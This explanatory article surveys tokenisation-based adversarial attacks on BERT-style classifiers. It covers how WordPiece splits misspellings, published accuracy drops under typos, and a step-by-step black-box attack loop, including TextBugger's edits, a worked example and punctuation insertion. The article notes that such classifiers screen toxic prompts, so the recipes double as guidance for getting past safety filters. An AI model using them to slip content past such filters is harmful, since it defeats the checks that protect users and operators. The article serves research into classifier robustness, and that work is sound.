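# Tokenisation-based adversarial attacks on text classifiers, and whether subword change tracks change in meaning

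## What does a BERT-style classifier read, and what counts as an attack on it?

A text classifier is a program that puts a text into one of a few fixed categories. It may label a film review positive or negative, sort a news item by topic, or estimate whether a claim is credible. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the text that makes the classifier give the wrong label, although a person would still give the text its original label. Some attacks swap words for near-synonyms, and others misspell a word or two.

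Many text classifiers are based on BERT, a language model from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*. BERT is an encoder, so it turns text into lists of numbers for a further task and does not write text. Encoders take little compute to run, and Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, found them still widely used for classification, often as the original BERT. One use they mention is spotting toxic prompts before a larger model answers them.

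BERT receives text as subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A typing error in one letter can therefore change several tokens at once. The changed tokens are easy to count, but it is much less clear whether that count tracks a change in meaning, either inside the model or for a human reader.

### From a film review to a label

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, print BERT's tokens for the film review line "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model gets it, turns these twelve words into thirteen tokens. Eleven of the words have their own entries in the vocabulary, but "communicates" does not, so the tokeniser splits it into `communicate` and `##s`, where the hash signs mark a piece that continues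 a word. The tokeniser also adds a special classification token (CLS) at the start of the text and a separator token at the end, which brings the total to fifteen.

Each token has a number that picks out its own row in a large table. Devlin and colleagues give the vocabulary as 30,000 entries. For the lower-case version of the base model, *Multi-label natural language processing to identify diagnosis and procedure codes from MIMIC-III* (2020) gives the table's size as 30,522 rows of 768 values. These roughly 23.4 million values make up about a fifth of the base model's 110 million parameters. They come from pre-training, in which BERT learned to fill in hidden tokens in books and English Wikipedia. The table does not record that `nature` and `nat` share their first three letters.

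BERT adds two vectors to each token's vector. One encodes the token's position in the text, and the other marks which half of a paired input the token belongs to, so it is the same throughout a single review. The sums go into the encoder, a stack of twelve layers in the base model. Each layer recomputes every token's vector by mixing in information from the tokens to its left and right. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) calls the vectors from the table static and those that leave the encoder contextual. The static vector for `nature` is the same in every text, while its contextual vector depends on the rest of the sentence.

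For classification only one of the fifteen final vectors matters directly, the one at the classification token. Call it C. Devlin and colleagues warn that C is not a meaningful summary of the text straight after pre-training. It becomes useful through fine-tuning, a further round of training on labelled examples that adjusts all the weights and adds one new matrix, W, with a row for each label. The label probabilities are then

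softmax(C Wᵀ)

where softmax is the function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. With two labels W has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 entries. If the score for "positive" came out at 2 and the score for "negative" at −1, the classifier would give "positive" a probability of about 0.95. The base model, fine-tuned in this way, labelled 93.5% of test sentences correctly on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews.

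### How WordPiece cuts up a word

BERT's tokeniser goes by the name WordPiece. Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, set out the procedure, which starts from text that earlier software has already cleaned up (for the lower-case model, this includes removing capitals):

1. Split the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks. The phrase "point-to-point" gives five units, because each hyphen stands alone.
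2. For each word, find the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, and output that entry.
3. Put the continuation mark `##` in front of the letters that remain, and again find the longest entry that matches their beginning. Repeat until no letters remain.
4. If at some stage no entry matches, throw away the pieces found so far and output a single unknown token (UNK) for the whole word.

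*WordPiece tokenization*, part of Hugging Face's online course, uses a toy vocabulary that makes the steps easy to follow by hand. The vocabulary's ten entries are `b`, `h`, `p`, `hu`, `hug`, `##g`, `##n`, `##s`, `##u` and `##gs`.

| Word | Run | Output |
|---|---|---|
| hugs | `hugs` is missing, `hug` is there; then `##s` is there | `hug`, `##s` |
| bugs | `bugs`, `bug` and `bu` are missing, `b` is there; then `##ugs` and `##ug` are missing, `##u` is there; then `##gs` is there | `b`, `##u`, `##gs` |
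| bum | `b` is there; then `##um` is missing, `##u` is there; then `##m` is missing | unknown token |
| mug | no entry begins with "m" | unknown token |

The words "hugs" and "bugs" differ in one letter and have no token in common.

The procedure is greedy, in that it takes the longest match at each step and never goes back to try a shorter one. With a toy vocabulary from Song and colleagues, it splits "abcdz" into `a`, `##b`, `##c`, `##dz`, but it returns the unknown token for "abcd" because the vocabulary has no `##d`. With BERT's real vocabulary, the unknown token should be rare for ordinary English spelling, since the vocabulary is built up from single characters. A misspelling normally breaks into pieces instead. When Kumar and colleagues changed "rather" to "rathee" in a noisy copy of the film review, WordPiece returned `rat` and `##hee`.

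The tokeniser matches text to its vocabulary by letters alone, so its splits don't always follow the structure of the word. It splits "lossless" into `loss` and `##less`, which are meaningful parts, but it can split even correctly spelled words in misleading places. In another review that Kumar and colleagues print, the surname of the actor Benjamin Bratt becomes `brat` and `##t`.

The vocabulary itself comes from a separate training step. Google never released its code for that step, so Hugging Face offers its account as a best guess from the literature. On this account the training program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces with the highest score:

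score = frequency of the pair ÷ (frequency of the first piece × frequency of the second piece)

Suppose a small corpus contains "hug" ten times, "pug" five times, "pun" twelve times, "bun" four times and "hugs" five times. The most common pair is "u" and "g", which occurs 20 times, but "u" occurs 36 times and "g" 20 times, so the pair scores 20 ÷ (36 × 20), or 1/36. The pair "g" and "s" occurs only five times but scores 5 ÷ (20 × 5), or 1/20, so the program joins it first. The score is higher for pieces that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

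### Byte-pair encoding and Unigram

Two other tokenisers are common. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) brought one of them, byte-pair encoding (BPE), into language processing by adapting a data compression method in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Training also starts from single characters, but it joins the most frequent pair each time and keeps an ordered list of these joins, called merges. To tokenise a new word, BPE splits it into characters and applies the merges in order. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example, a tokeniser trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

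BPE and WordPiece can split a word differently even when they share a vocabulary. With the ten-entry vocabulary above, WordPiece splits "hugs" into `hug` and `##s`. Replaying the merges that built that vocabulary gives `hu` and `##gs`, because "g" merges with "s" before it can join "hu". According to *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022), "wordpiece" originally meant a BPE-type method, and BERT's longest-match tokeniser later took over the name. A common variant, byte-level BPE, starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters, so no input can fall outside the vocabulary.

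The Unigram tokeniser, which Kudo (2018) proposed in *Subword Regularization*, attaches a probability to every entry and scores a segmentation by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces:

P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

The tokeniser outputs the segmentation whose piece probabilities have the highest product. Suppose that "hug" has probability 0.02, "s" 0.05, and "hu" and "gs" 0.01 each. Then "hug" plus "s" scores 0.001 and "hu" plus "gs" scores 0.0001, so the tokeniser chooses the first. Training works in the opposite direction from BPE. It starts with a large pool of candidate pieces and repeatedly drops those whose removal least lowers the probability of the training text, but always keeps the single characters.

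Kudo also lists five ways to split "Hello World" using the same vocabulary, including "Hell", "o", "world" and "H", "ello", "world". The letters are identical, but a neural network receives different numbers for each split and treats them as different inputs. The segmentation a tokeniser normally produces for a text is the text's canonical tokenisation. It is one of many possible segmentations, and the model's behaviour depends on which one is used.

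Encoder families use different tokenisers. BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA use WordPiece, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*. RoBERTa, a retrained and stronger BERT, uses BPE with a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, according to *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025). ALBERT and XLNet use Unigram, which Hugging Face describes in *Unigram tokenization*.

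For some years most new encoders kept BERT's tokeniser. Warner and colleagues' ModernBERT instead uses a BPE vocabulary of 50,368 entries, though it keeps BERT's classification and separator tokens. Later encoders use a variety of tokenisers. Lac and Wu (2026), in *NeoMME*, trained a byte-level BPE tokeniser with 131,072 entries whose merges may cross word boundaries, so one token can cover a whole phrase. Icelandic encoders in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) also use byte-level BPE. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) and the Portuguese *BERTomelo* (2026) use Unigram, and *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) reports a byte-level form of WordPiece. Most published attacks on classifiers targeted BERT or its close relatives, so their findings about WordPiece may not apply to these newer models.

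### What makes a changed text an adversarial example

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed a definition in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that keeps apart two things which earlier work had often mixed. Let F be the classifier and x a text that F labels correctly. A changed text x′ is an adversarial example if

- G(F, x′) is true, where G is the attacker's goal, and
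- Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i from 1 to n, where C₁ to Cₙ are constraints on how x′ may differ from x.

In an untargeted attack, G requires only that F(x′) differ from F(x), whereas in a targeted attack it requires one particular wrong label. These goals are the same when there are only two labels, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. Morris and colleagues give an example that fooled a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. The original text advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and BERT correctly labelled it negative. Changing "film" to "films" changed the label to positive.

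The goal is easy to check by running the classifier on x′. The constraints are more difficult. Without them, an attacker could replace a bad review with a good one and claim success when the label changed. The correct label must stay the same, but no formula can guarantee that. The constraints therefore require x′ to be close to the original text, usually in meaning, on the assumption that texts with the same meaning should have the same label.

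That assumption mostly holds for sentiment and topic, but it can fail for other tasks. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The assumption may also fail for credibility, since a reader could reasonably take careless spelling as evidence against a source.

### Why closeness is harder to define for text than for images

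Research on adversarial examples in image recognition had a simpler notion of closeness. A picture is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every number by an amount too small to see. The changed picture looks identical to the original, so it clearly shows the same thing.

Text allows no such shift, because characters are discrete and, as Morris and colleagues observe, two different strings are never entirely indistinguishable. The closest thing to an invisible edit is swapping in a lookalike character, such as a lowercase "l" for a capital "I". Roth and colleagues find that such swaps tend to be either almost impossible to spot or very obvious, depending on the font. The model's token vectors are lists of numbers, so they could in principle change by tiny amounts. But a vector slightly different from the one for `film` will generally not match any token, so an attacker who can only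 type text cannot supply it.

Attacks on text can't rely on the changed text looking the same as the original, so they use other criteria. Three of these are easy to confuse: that few characters changed, that the text is easy to read, and that it means the same. Changed characters are usually measured by character edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The examples below come from Roth, Morris, Kumar and their colleagues. The edit counts are calculated from this definition, so swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits.

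| Change | Edit distance | Easy to read, by ordinary judgement? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| achieve → acheive | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| it's over 100°F → it's over 102°F | 1 | Yes | No |
| a summer's day → a winter's day | 4 | Yes | No |
| directions → dirsctioje | 3 | No | Only if the reader can recover the word |
| why → wherefore | 7 | Yes, for someone who knows the old word | Yes |

The smallest edit in the table changes the meaning and the largest does not. Roth and colleagues count the thermometer example as a failure to preserve meaning. A person who only wants to know that it is hot will not care about two degrees, but in a medical or engineering text the change in meaning would be indisputable. Edit distance is easy to compute and measures how much typing the attacker did, but limiting it does not ensure that a reader would understand the text or take the same meaning from it.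 Roth and colleagues remark that attacks which allow any character as a replacement are designed only to keep the change small, not to preserve meaning.

Readability and meaning are more closely related, but a text can stay readable while its meaning changes, as when "a summer's day" becomes "a winter's day". A misspelled word keeps its meaning as long as the reader can work out which word the writer intended, and this is how Morris and colleagues justify counting misspelling attacks among those that preserve meaning.

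They list four kinds of constraint: semantics, grammaticality, overlap (which includes edit distance) and non-suspicion, which means that a text should not look tampered with. Readability is not on the list. It is related to non-suspicion, but a readable text can still look altered. For example, "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is easy to read and plainly not what Shakespeare wrote. How much suspicion matters depends on the setting. A spelling mistake that passes in a small child's homework would stand out in an academic paper, and people who knowingly download a pirated document may not mind visible alterations.

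### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker edits

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim model, the classifier under attack. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which the attacker gets by submitting texts. TextFooler, one of the synonym attacks that Morris and colleagues examine, is a black-box attack. It ranks the words of a text by their importance to the prediction, then replaces them one at a time with synonyms until the label changes.

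A white-box attack can also use the model's weights, and through them its gradients. The gradient of the loss (the number that training tries to make small) gives the direction in which a small movement of the input vectors would increase the error fastest. If e is the vector of the present token and e′ the vector of a possible replacement, then

(gradient of the loss at e) · (e′ − e)

estimates how much the replacement would raise the loss. A single backward pass through the network supplies the gradient, after which the attacker can rank a great many candidates by simple multiplication. A black-box attacker would have to try them one at a time. The estimate is rough. It assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the original text and that the other tokens stay as they are, and Roth and colleagues think that in most cases neither assumption holds, although the search usually succeeds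 anyway. The attack that produced the 102°F example, by Wallace and colleagues, uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then measures the effect of each candidate on it directly.

Attacks also differ in the unit that the attacker edits. A character-level attack changes letters, as in "acheive" for "achieve". A word-level attack replaces whole words, as in "films" for "film". In their survey, Roth and colleagues call both kinds "token-modification" attacks, but they use "token" for whatever unit the attacker changes, not for the subword token that the model receives.

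Neither label determines what happens to the subword tokens. Kumar and colleagues' noisy copy of the film review contains the typing errors "abd" for "and" and "natuee" for "nature", each at an edit distance of one. BERT's vocabulary contains "abd", so one token replaces another, but it does not contain "natuee", so the model receives `nat`, `##ue` and `##e` instead of the single token `nature`.

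## Why can one changed letter overturn a prediction?

A misspelling such as "natuee" for "nature" can change the predicted label for two reasons. The subword pieces that replace the word may shift the classifier towards the wrong label, or the classifier may have needed the original word, which is now missing. Early work on misspellings in BERT attributed most of the damage to the pieces, but later measurements suggest that losing the word explains much of it.

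### From a wrong letter to a wrong label

Common words usually have a token of their own. During pre-training, every occurrence of such a word adjusts the same row of BERT's table, so the row's vector comes to reflect how people use the word. A misspelling doesn't benefit from this training, because the tokeniser only accepts exact matches. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, a study of scrambled words, point out that if "person" is a single token, then "peorsn" is a different item for the model. Nothing marks it as a misspelling of "person". Misspellings therefore do the most harm to words with their own tokens, and *TokSuite* (2025) reports that, in generative models, tokenisers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to such errors.

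How much of a misspelled word survives WordPiece's longest-match procedure depends on what the vocabulary happens to contain. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, print two splits that turn out very differently:

- "robustnesss", with an extra "s", becomes `robust`, `##ness`, `##s`. The correct spelling gives `robust` and `##ness`, so both original tokens survive and the model gets one stray token as well.
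- "inspird", for "inspire", becomes `ins`, `##pi`, `##rd`. The error is in the last letter, but the vocabulary evidently has no entry for "inspir", "inspi" or "insp", so the tokeniser falls back to the first three letters.

BERT learned the vectors for the short pieces from other words. Kumar and colleagues argue that the vectors for `communicate` and `##s` together approximate "communicates" fairly well, but that no combination of the vectors for `nat`, `##ue` and `##e` approximates "nature". The extra tokens also shift everything that follows. In the noisy film review from the previous section, four misspelled words raise the count from 13 tokens to 17, and "beautiful" moves from tenth place to twelfth, so it gets a different position vector even though it is spelled correctly.

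The encoder can still use the rest of the sentence, and BERT was pre-trained to fill in hidden words. Sperduti and Moreo measured how well this works for words such as "form" and "from", which become identical when their middle letters are sorted alphabetically. They hid one such word in each of about 2.55 million sentences from the British National Corpus and compared BERT's scores for the possible originals. The correct word scored highest in 96.6% of the sentences. This was easier than repairing a real misspelling, since the rest of the sentence was intact and there were only a few candidates.

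Some words were much harder to restore. When the hidden word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre", the correct word ranked higher only 39% of the time, presumably because both are nouns that fit in similar places. Sentiment words have the same problem. The context "a ... film" suggests an adjective, but "dull" fits as well as "lovely". Context may therefore not restore the one adjective that decides the label, even though it can often restore a misspelled "the", which the classifier hardly needs.

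### One error in the most informative word

Sun and colleagues tested how much the choice of word matters. They fine-tuned the lower-case base model on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the source of SST-2, and attacked it on the 872 development sentences. Their white-box attack computed the gradient of the loss for each token, selected the token with the largest gradient, and traced it back to its word. It generated several plausible misspellings of that word, for example by dropping a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key.

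The attack ran the classifier on each candidate and stopped if the label changed. If no candidate worked, it kept the one with the best score and repeated the process, up to a fixed number of errors. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also placed errors in the words with the smallest gradients and in random words. The classifier's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Errors allowed | Most informative words | Random words | Least informative words |
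|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

A single error in the most informative word lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, compared with about one point for the least informative word. (Elsewhere the paper gives 70.3% instead of 69.0% for what appears to be the same test.) These are worst-case figures, because the search tried several misspellings and only one had to work. This probably also explains why ten errors in random words lowered accuracy to 39.3%, when a two-label classifier would still get around 50% by guessing if the errors only hid the sentiment.

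The attack on the most informative words levelled off at 53%. Sun and colleagues explain that the words with the largest gradients already contained errors by then, so the attack had stopped changing new words. They also found that extra letters did the least harm and hitting a wrong key did the most, as in "0wn" or "9wn" for "own".

The paper also reports a test in which ten people looked for errors in 100 of the sentences, with three seconds for each. With one error per sentence, readers spotted it in an average of 15.9 sentences when it was in the most informative word, and 19.8 when it was in the least informative one. With up to five errors per sentence, they spotted at least one in an average of 18.8 sentences when the errors were in the most informative words, and 41.3 when they were in the least informative ones.

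Sun and colleagues conclude that people and BERT are sensitive to different errors, and that readers more easily notice a slip in a very common word, such as "ut" for "it". But with one error, the difference is only about four sentences in 100. The larger difference with five errors is hard to interpret because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, so sentences with errors in informative words probably contained fewer errors to find. The test also measured only whether people notice errors at a glance, not how they would interpret or label the sentence.

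### Keyboard errors at random

Ordinary typists don't target the most informative word when they make typos, so Kumar and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters with their neighbours on the keyboard, raising the share of replaced characters in steps of 2.5 percentage points to 22.5%. They used two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and the longer IMDb film reviews, and scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall. A third dataset, STS-B, contains sentence pairs rated for similarity from 0 to 5. For this dataset, the score is the correlation between BERT's ratings and the reference ratings.

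| Characters changed | Five-letter words with an error (calculated) | IMDb | SST-2 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The second column, which is not from the paper, assumes that errors fall on letters independently. Even a low error rate can then damage a large share of words. At 5%, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 10%, about two in five such words contain an error, which is far worse than most people's typing.

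Unlike Sun and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues added the errors before they split the data into training and test sets. The classifier was therefore trained on noisy examples, but its scores still fell steeply. One likely reason is that random errors rarely repeat, and training on "natuee" teaches a classifier little about "nsture".

Random replacement may also be somewhat more harmful than real typos. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), describes a study by Ravichander and colleagues in which people retyped questions without being able to correct their mistakes. On average, artificial errors harmed question-answering models slightly more than these natural ones did.

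The harm also depends on the task. The survey cites a 2007 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which errors in up to 40% of the words did less harm than expected to older topic classifiers, which relied on word counts. They suggested that many of the damaged words carried little information and that enough informative words remained. A news report about football may mention teams, goals and players many times, whereas the verdict of a one-line review may depend on a single word. But the IMDb scores show that BERT-type models can still be vulnerable on longer texts. The survey also reports that, in Moradi and Samwald (2021), artificial misspellings reduced RoBERTa's accuracy in text classification by 33%.

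### Why swapping the tokeniser settles little

Kumar and colleagues blamed WordPiece for the drop and tried two replacements on STS-B. One split the text only at spaces, and the other cut words into strings of up to six characters. Both did worse than WordPiece at every error rate. With 5% of the characters changed, WordPiece scored 0.75, splitting at spaces 0.59, and the character strings 0.60.

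Kumar and colleagues did not pre-train BERT again for the replacement tokenisers, so this result does not show that WordPiece is better. The model kept its old table of vectors, and anything missing from its vocabulary became the unknown token. Even on clean text, splitting at spaces lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.69, and using the character strings lowered it to 0.73. The trial mostly measured how badly a model works with a tokeniser it was not trained for. A fair comparison would pre-train a separate model with each tokeniser.

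Sperduti and Moreo's study shows how much a model can learn from scrambled text. They trained two small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia, one on normal text and one on text with the middle letters of every word in alphabetical order. Each model had its own WordPiece vocabulary, as large as BERT's. In the scrambled text, "people" became "pelope", which was common enough to get its own token. After 500,000 training steps, the normal model averaged 0.712 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the scrambled model averaged 0.675. After two million steps, the scrambled model reached 0.709.

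Strange spellings are therefore not a great obstacle in themselves if the model has trained on them enough. The scrambled model, however, needed four times as many steps to come this close, and it remained weaker at judging grammar. Sorting the letters also gives a word the same new form every time, so the model can learn "pelope" like any other word. But typing errors spread a word over many rare forms, none of which occurs often enough for the model to learn it well.

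### Misleading pieces or a missing word?

If the pieces of a misspelled word mislead the classifier, misspelling a word should do more harm than deleting it. If the main problem is that the original word is missing, both should do about the same harm.

Sun and colleagues ran a rough version of this test. They gave the misspellings they had chosen against BERT to an older type of network that uses GloVe, a table with one vector per whole word. A misspelled word often has no entry in such a table, so the network loses the word but gets no misleading pieces. One error lowered this network's accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0%, and BERT's from 92.9% to 70.3%. The comparison exaggerates BERT's relative weakness, because they had searched for the errors that hurt BERT most.

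In other studies, random misspellings did more harm than random word deletions. According to Sperduti and Moreo's survey, Yang and Gao (2019) found misspellings significantly more harmful to BERT than adding or removing whole words. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors, measuring how well the similarity of two vectors agreed with human ratings on STS-B. The models kept 51–63% of their clean score after random changes to 10% of the characters, compared with 87–89% after the removal of 10% of the words.

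These two rates are not equivalent, however. As calculated above, changing 10% of the characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. To compare like with like, one has to ask what would happen if 41% of the words disappeared. Tao and colleagues found that the share of the score that survives word removal follows nearly the same curve for all nine models:

share kept ≈ e^(−1.5 × share of words removed)

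For 41% of the words this gives e^(−0.615), or about 54%, which is within the range they measured for misspellings. On this estimate, misspelling a word harms these models' performance about as much as removing it, and the pieces it is split into do little additional harm on average. The estimate is rough because words vary in length, and long words, which often carry more of the content, are more likely to contain an error. The models also rated similarity rather than assigning labels.

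Fragmentation still matters on this reading because it makes the word unavailable to the model. If the model received single characters, one wrong letter would leave the others in place. Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, a character-level encoder. They gave it the same additional training as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, then changed 10% of the characters. CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the three subword models kept 49–55%. All four were about equally robust to missing words. Access to the intact letters seems to prevent roughly a third of the loss, although CANINE also differs in its pre-training.

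In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared BERT with PIXEL, an encoder that receives text as an image and has no subword vocabulary. They fine-tuned both on 24,000 correctly spelled SST-2 examples and then simulated common typing errors. At the highest error rate, 40%, BERT's input had 29.8% more tokens, and BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy. The length of PIXEL's input hardly changed, and PIXEL lost only 3.5%. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, BERT lost 23.7% and PIXEL lost 7.2%.

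However, PIXEL is harder to train and less accurate on clean text. In a separate SST-2 comparison, it scored 85.9%, compared with BERT's 92.3%. Tang and colleagues also caution that the two models differ in architecture and training objective, so their results do not isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

A more direct test would break up a word without misspelling it. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, built such a control for generative models. The misspelling "youneg" becomes two tokens, "you" and "neg", so they also split the correctly spelled "young" into two tokens, "y" and "oung". They used this control to find neurons that respond to misspellings and not merely to unusual splits. With a classifier, the same control could show how much of the damage comes from the split alone.

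Average losses and controls of this kind don't show what a deliberate attacker can achieve. Random errors produce varied pieces, many of which may be harmless. An attacker can try many misspellings of a word and keep the one whose pieces push the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. Misleading pieces may therefore matter more in an attack than in ordinary typing.

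## How do black-box attacks choose a misspelling?

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can find a damaging misspelling by trial and error. Trying every misspelling of every word would take far too long, so most attacks first identify the words the prediction depends on. They then test a handful of misspellings of those words and keep the most harmful ones. The best-known attacks of this kind don't use the subword tokens, which change only as a side effect of changing the letters.

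### The common loop

These attacks need a victim model that returns a score for each label, such as a probability, and not just the label itself. Each text that the attacker submits counts as one query. A typical attack runs as follows:

1. Submit the original text and record the score for the correct label.
2. Remove each word in turn, submit the shortened text, and rank the words by how far the score falls.
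3. Take the highest-ranked word and generate several misspellings of it.
4. Discard any misspelling that breaks a constraint, for example because it is a different English word.
5. Submit the text with each remaining misspelling and keep the one with the lowest score.
6. Stop if the label has changed. If not, leave the misspelling in place and go back to step 3 with the next word.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, write the ranking score of step 2 as

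importance of wⱼ = F(w₁, …, wₘ) − F(w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁, …, wₘ)

where F is the classifier's score for the correct label and w₁ to wₘ are the words of the text. There are small variations. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), a word-replacement attack, puts BERT's mask token in the word's place instead of removing it, so the other words keep their places. The basic design is still in use: *destroR* (2025), a set of attacks on classifiers for Bangla text, also ranks words by importance before it swaps them.

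### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels the five-word review "a warm and funny film" as positive, with a probability of 0.96. All the scores in this example are invented. The attacker first removes each word in turn:

| Word removed | Score for "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| warm | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| and | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| funny | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.02 |

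This takes six queries, one for the original and five for the shortened texts. The word "funny" matters most, so the attacker starts there. No single misspelling of "funny" changes the label, but "fnuny" lowers the score the most, so it stays in the text while the attacker moves on to "warm":

| Candidate | Edit | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| funy | Drop a letter | 0.66 |
| fnuny | Swap two letters | 0.58 |
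| fumny | Hit a neighbouring key | 0.61 |
| fun ny | Insert a space | 0.88 |
| wrm (with "fnuny") | Drop a letter | 0.52 |
| wram (with "fnuny") | Swap two letters | 0.41 |
| warn (with "fnuny") | Hit a neighbouring key | Not submitted |
| wa rm (with "fnuny") | Insert a space | 0.55 |

The filter rejects "warn" because it is a real word with a different meaning. The attacker can check this in a dictionary without querying the victim. The text "a wram and fnuny film" scores 0.41, which is below one half, so the label changes to negative and the attack stops. The attack takes 1 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 13 queries in total. Trying every combination of four misspellings or no change for each of the five words would have meant considering 5⁵ = 3,125 texts.

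The greedy loop makes this saving but can miss effective combinations of edits, because it ranks the words once and never reconsiders an edit. If two words express the same sentiment, removing either one may hardly lower the score, since the other still supports the prediction. Both can then rank too low, even though misspelling both would change the label.

Comparing the two kinds of query can also help show whether a misspelling harms the classifier through its misleading pieces or through the loss of the original word. In this invented example, removing "funny" lowers the score to 0.70 and replacing it with "fnuny" lowers it to 0.58, so the pieces do some harm of their own. The candidate "fun ny" does less harm than removal because it keeps the word "fun". A real attack collects both scores for every word it misspells, so a researcher could make this comparison from its records. The researcher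 would need to include the rejected candidates, because the attack keeps only the most harmful of the several it tries.

### TextBugger's five edits

Li and colleagues' attack, TextBugger, generates five candidates for each word, subject to some restrictions:

| Edit | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | weak → wea k | Only in words of fewer than six letters |
| Delete a letter | foolish → folish | Not the first or last letter |
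| Swap two neighbouring letters | foolish → fooilsh | Only in words of more than four letters, and not the first or last letter |
| Replace a character | foolish → fo0lish | A lookalike or a neighbouring key |
| Replace the word | foolish → silly | One of the five nearest words in a GloVe table |

TextBugger inserts spaces only into short words because a space might split a longer word into two real words. It also requires the whole text to stay similar to the original, as measured by a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences. If the similarity falls to 0.8 or below, the attack on that text stops.

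Ranking every word in a long text takes many queries. Li and colleagues report that IMDb reviews average about 216 words. An attack that ranks all of them and then tests five candidates for each of ten words uses 1 + 216 + 50 = 267 queries, about four in five of them for the ranking. TextBugger therefore ranks sentences before words. It submits each sentence separately, ignores those whose label differs from that of the whole review, and starts with the highest-scoring sentence. For a review of ten sentences with about 22 words each, ranking the sentences and then the words of the top sentence would take around 32 queries instead of 216.

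Li and colleagues tested the attack on ten sentiment classifiers, nine of them online services such as Google Cloud NLP and Amazon AWS Comprehend. On IMDb reviews, it succeeded in 65.7% to 100% of cases and changed 1.2% to 8.9% of the words. In one review, replacing single characters in "Unfortunately" and "terrible" with lookalikes and putting a space into "weak" changed the output of Amazon's classifier from 100% negative to 89% positive.

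Much of this success seems to come from choosing the right words. Li and colleagues also attacked three older types of classifier, using access to the classifiers' internals. Changing 10% of the words at random succeeded in less than 3% of cases, whereas TextBugger succeeded in 80% to 95% and usually changed fewer words. Sun and colleagues found a similar but smaller contrast for BERT.

Li and colleagues designed TextBugger on the assumption that classifiers have a dictionary of whole words, so a misspelling replaces the word with "unknown". This does not hold for BERT, whose WordPiece tokeniser normally breaks the misspelling into pieces that may preserve part of the word. TextBugger also sometimes changed a prediction by writing "No" for "no", which would not work on the lower-case version of BERT because it ignores capitals.

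### Hyphens and apostrophes

Inserting a punctuation mark into a word has a more predictable effect on WordPiece. The tokeniser splits text at punctuation marks before it searches the vocabulary, so it always looks up "withou't" as "withou", an apostrophe and "t".

Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, built an attack from such insertions. It follows the common loop but skips very common words such as "the". For each remaining word, the candidates are all the versions with one hyphen or apostrophe inserted inside it. In one example, a negative review ends with "the movie is without intent", and changing "without" to "withou't" made the classifier label the review positive. TextFooler, the synonym attack, changed several words of the same review, turning "sick and demented humor" into "psychopathic and coot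 humor".

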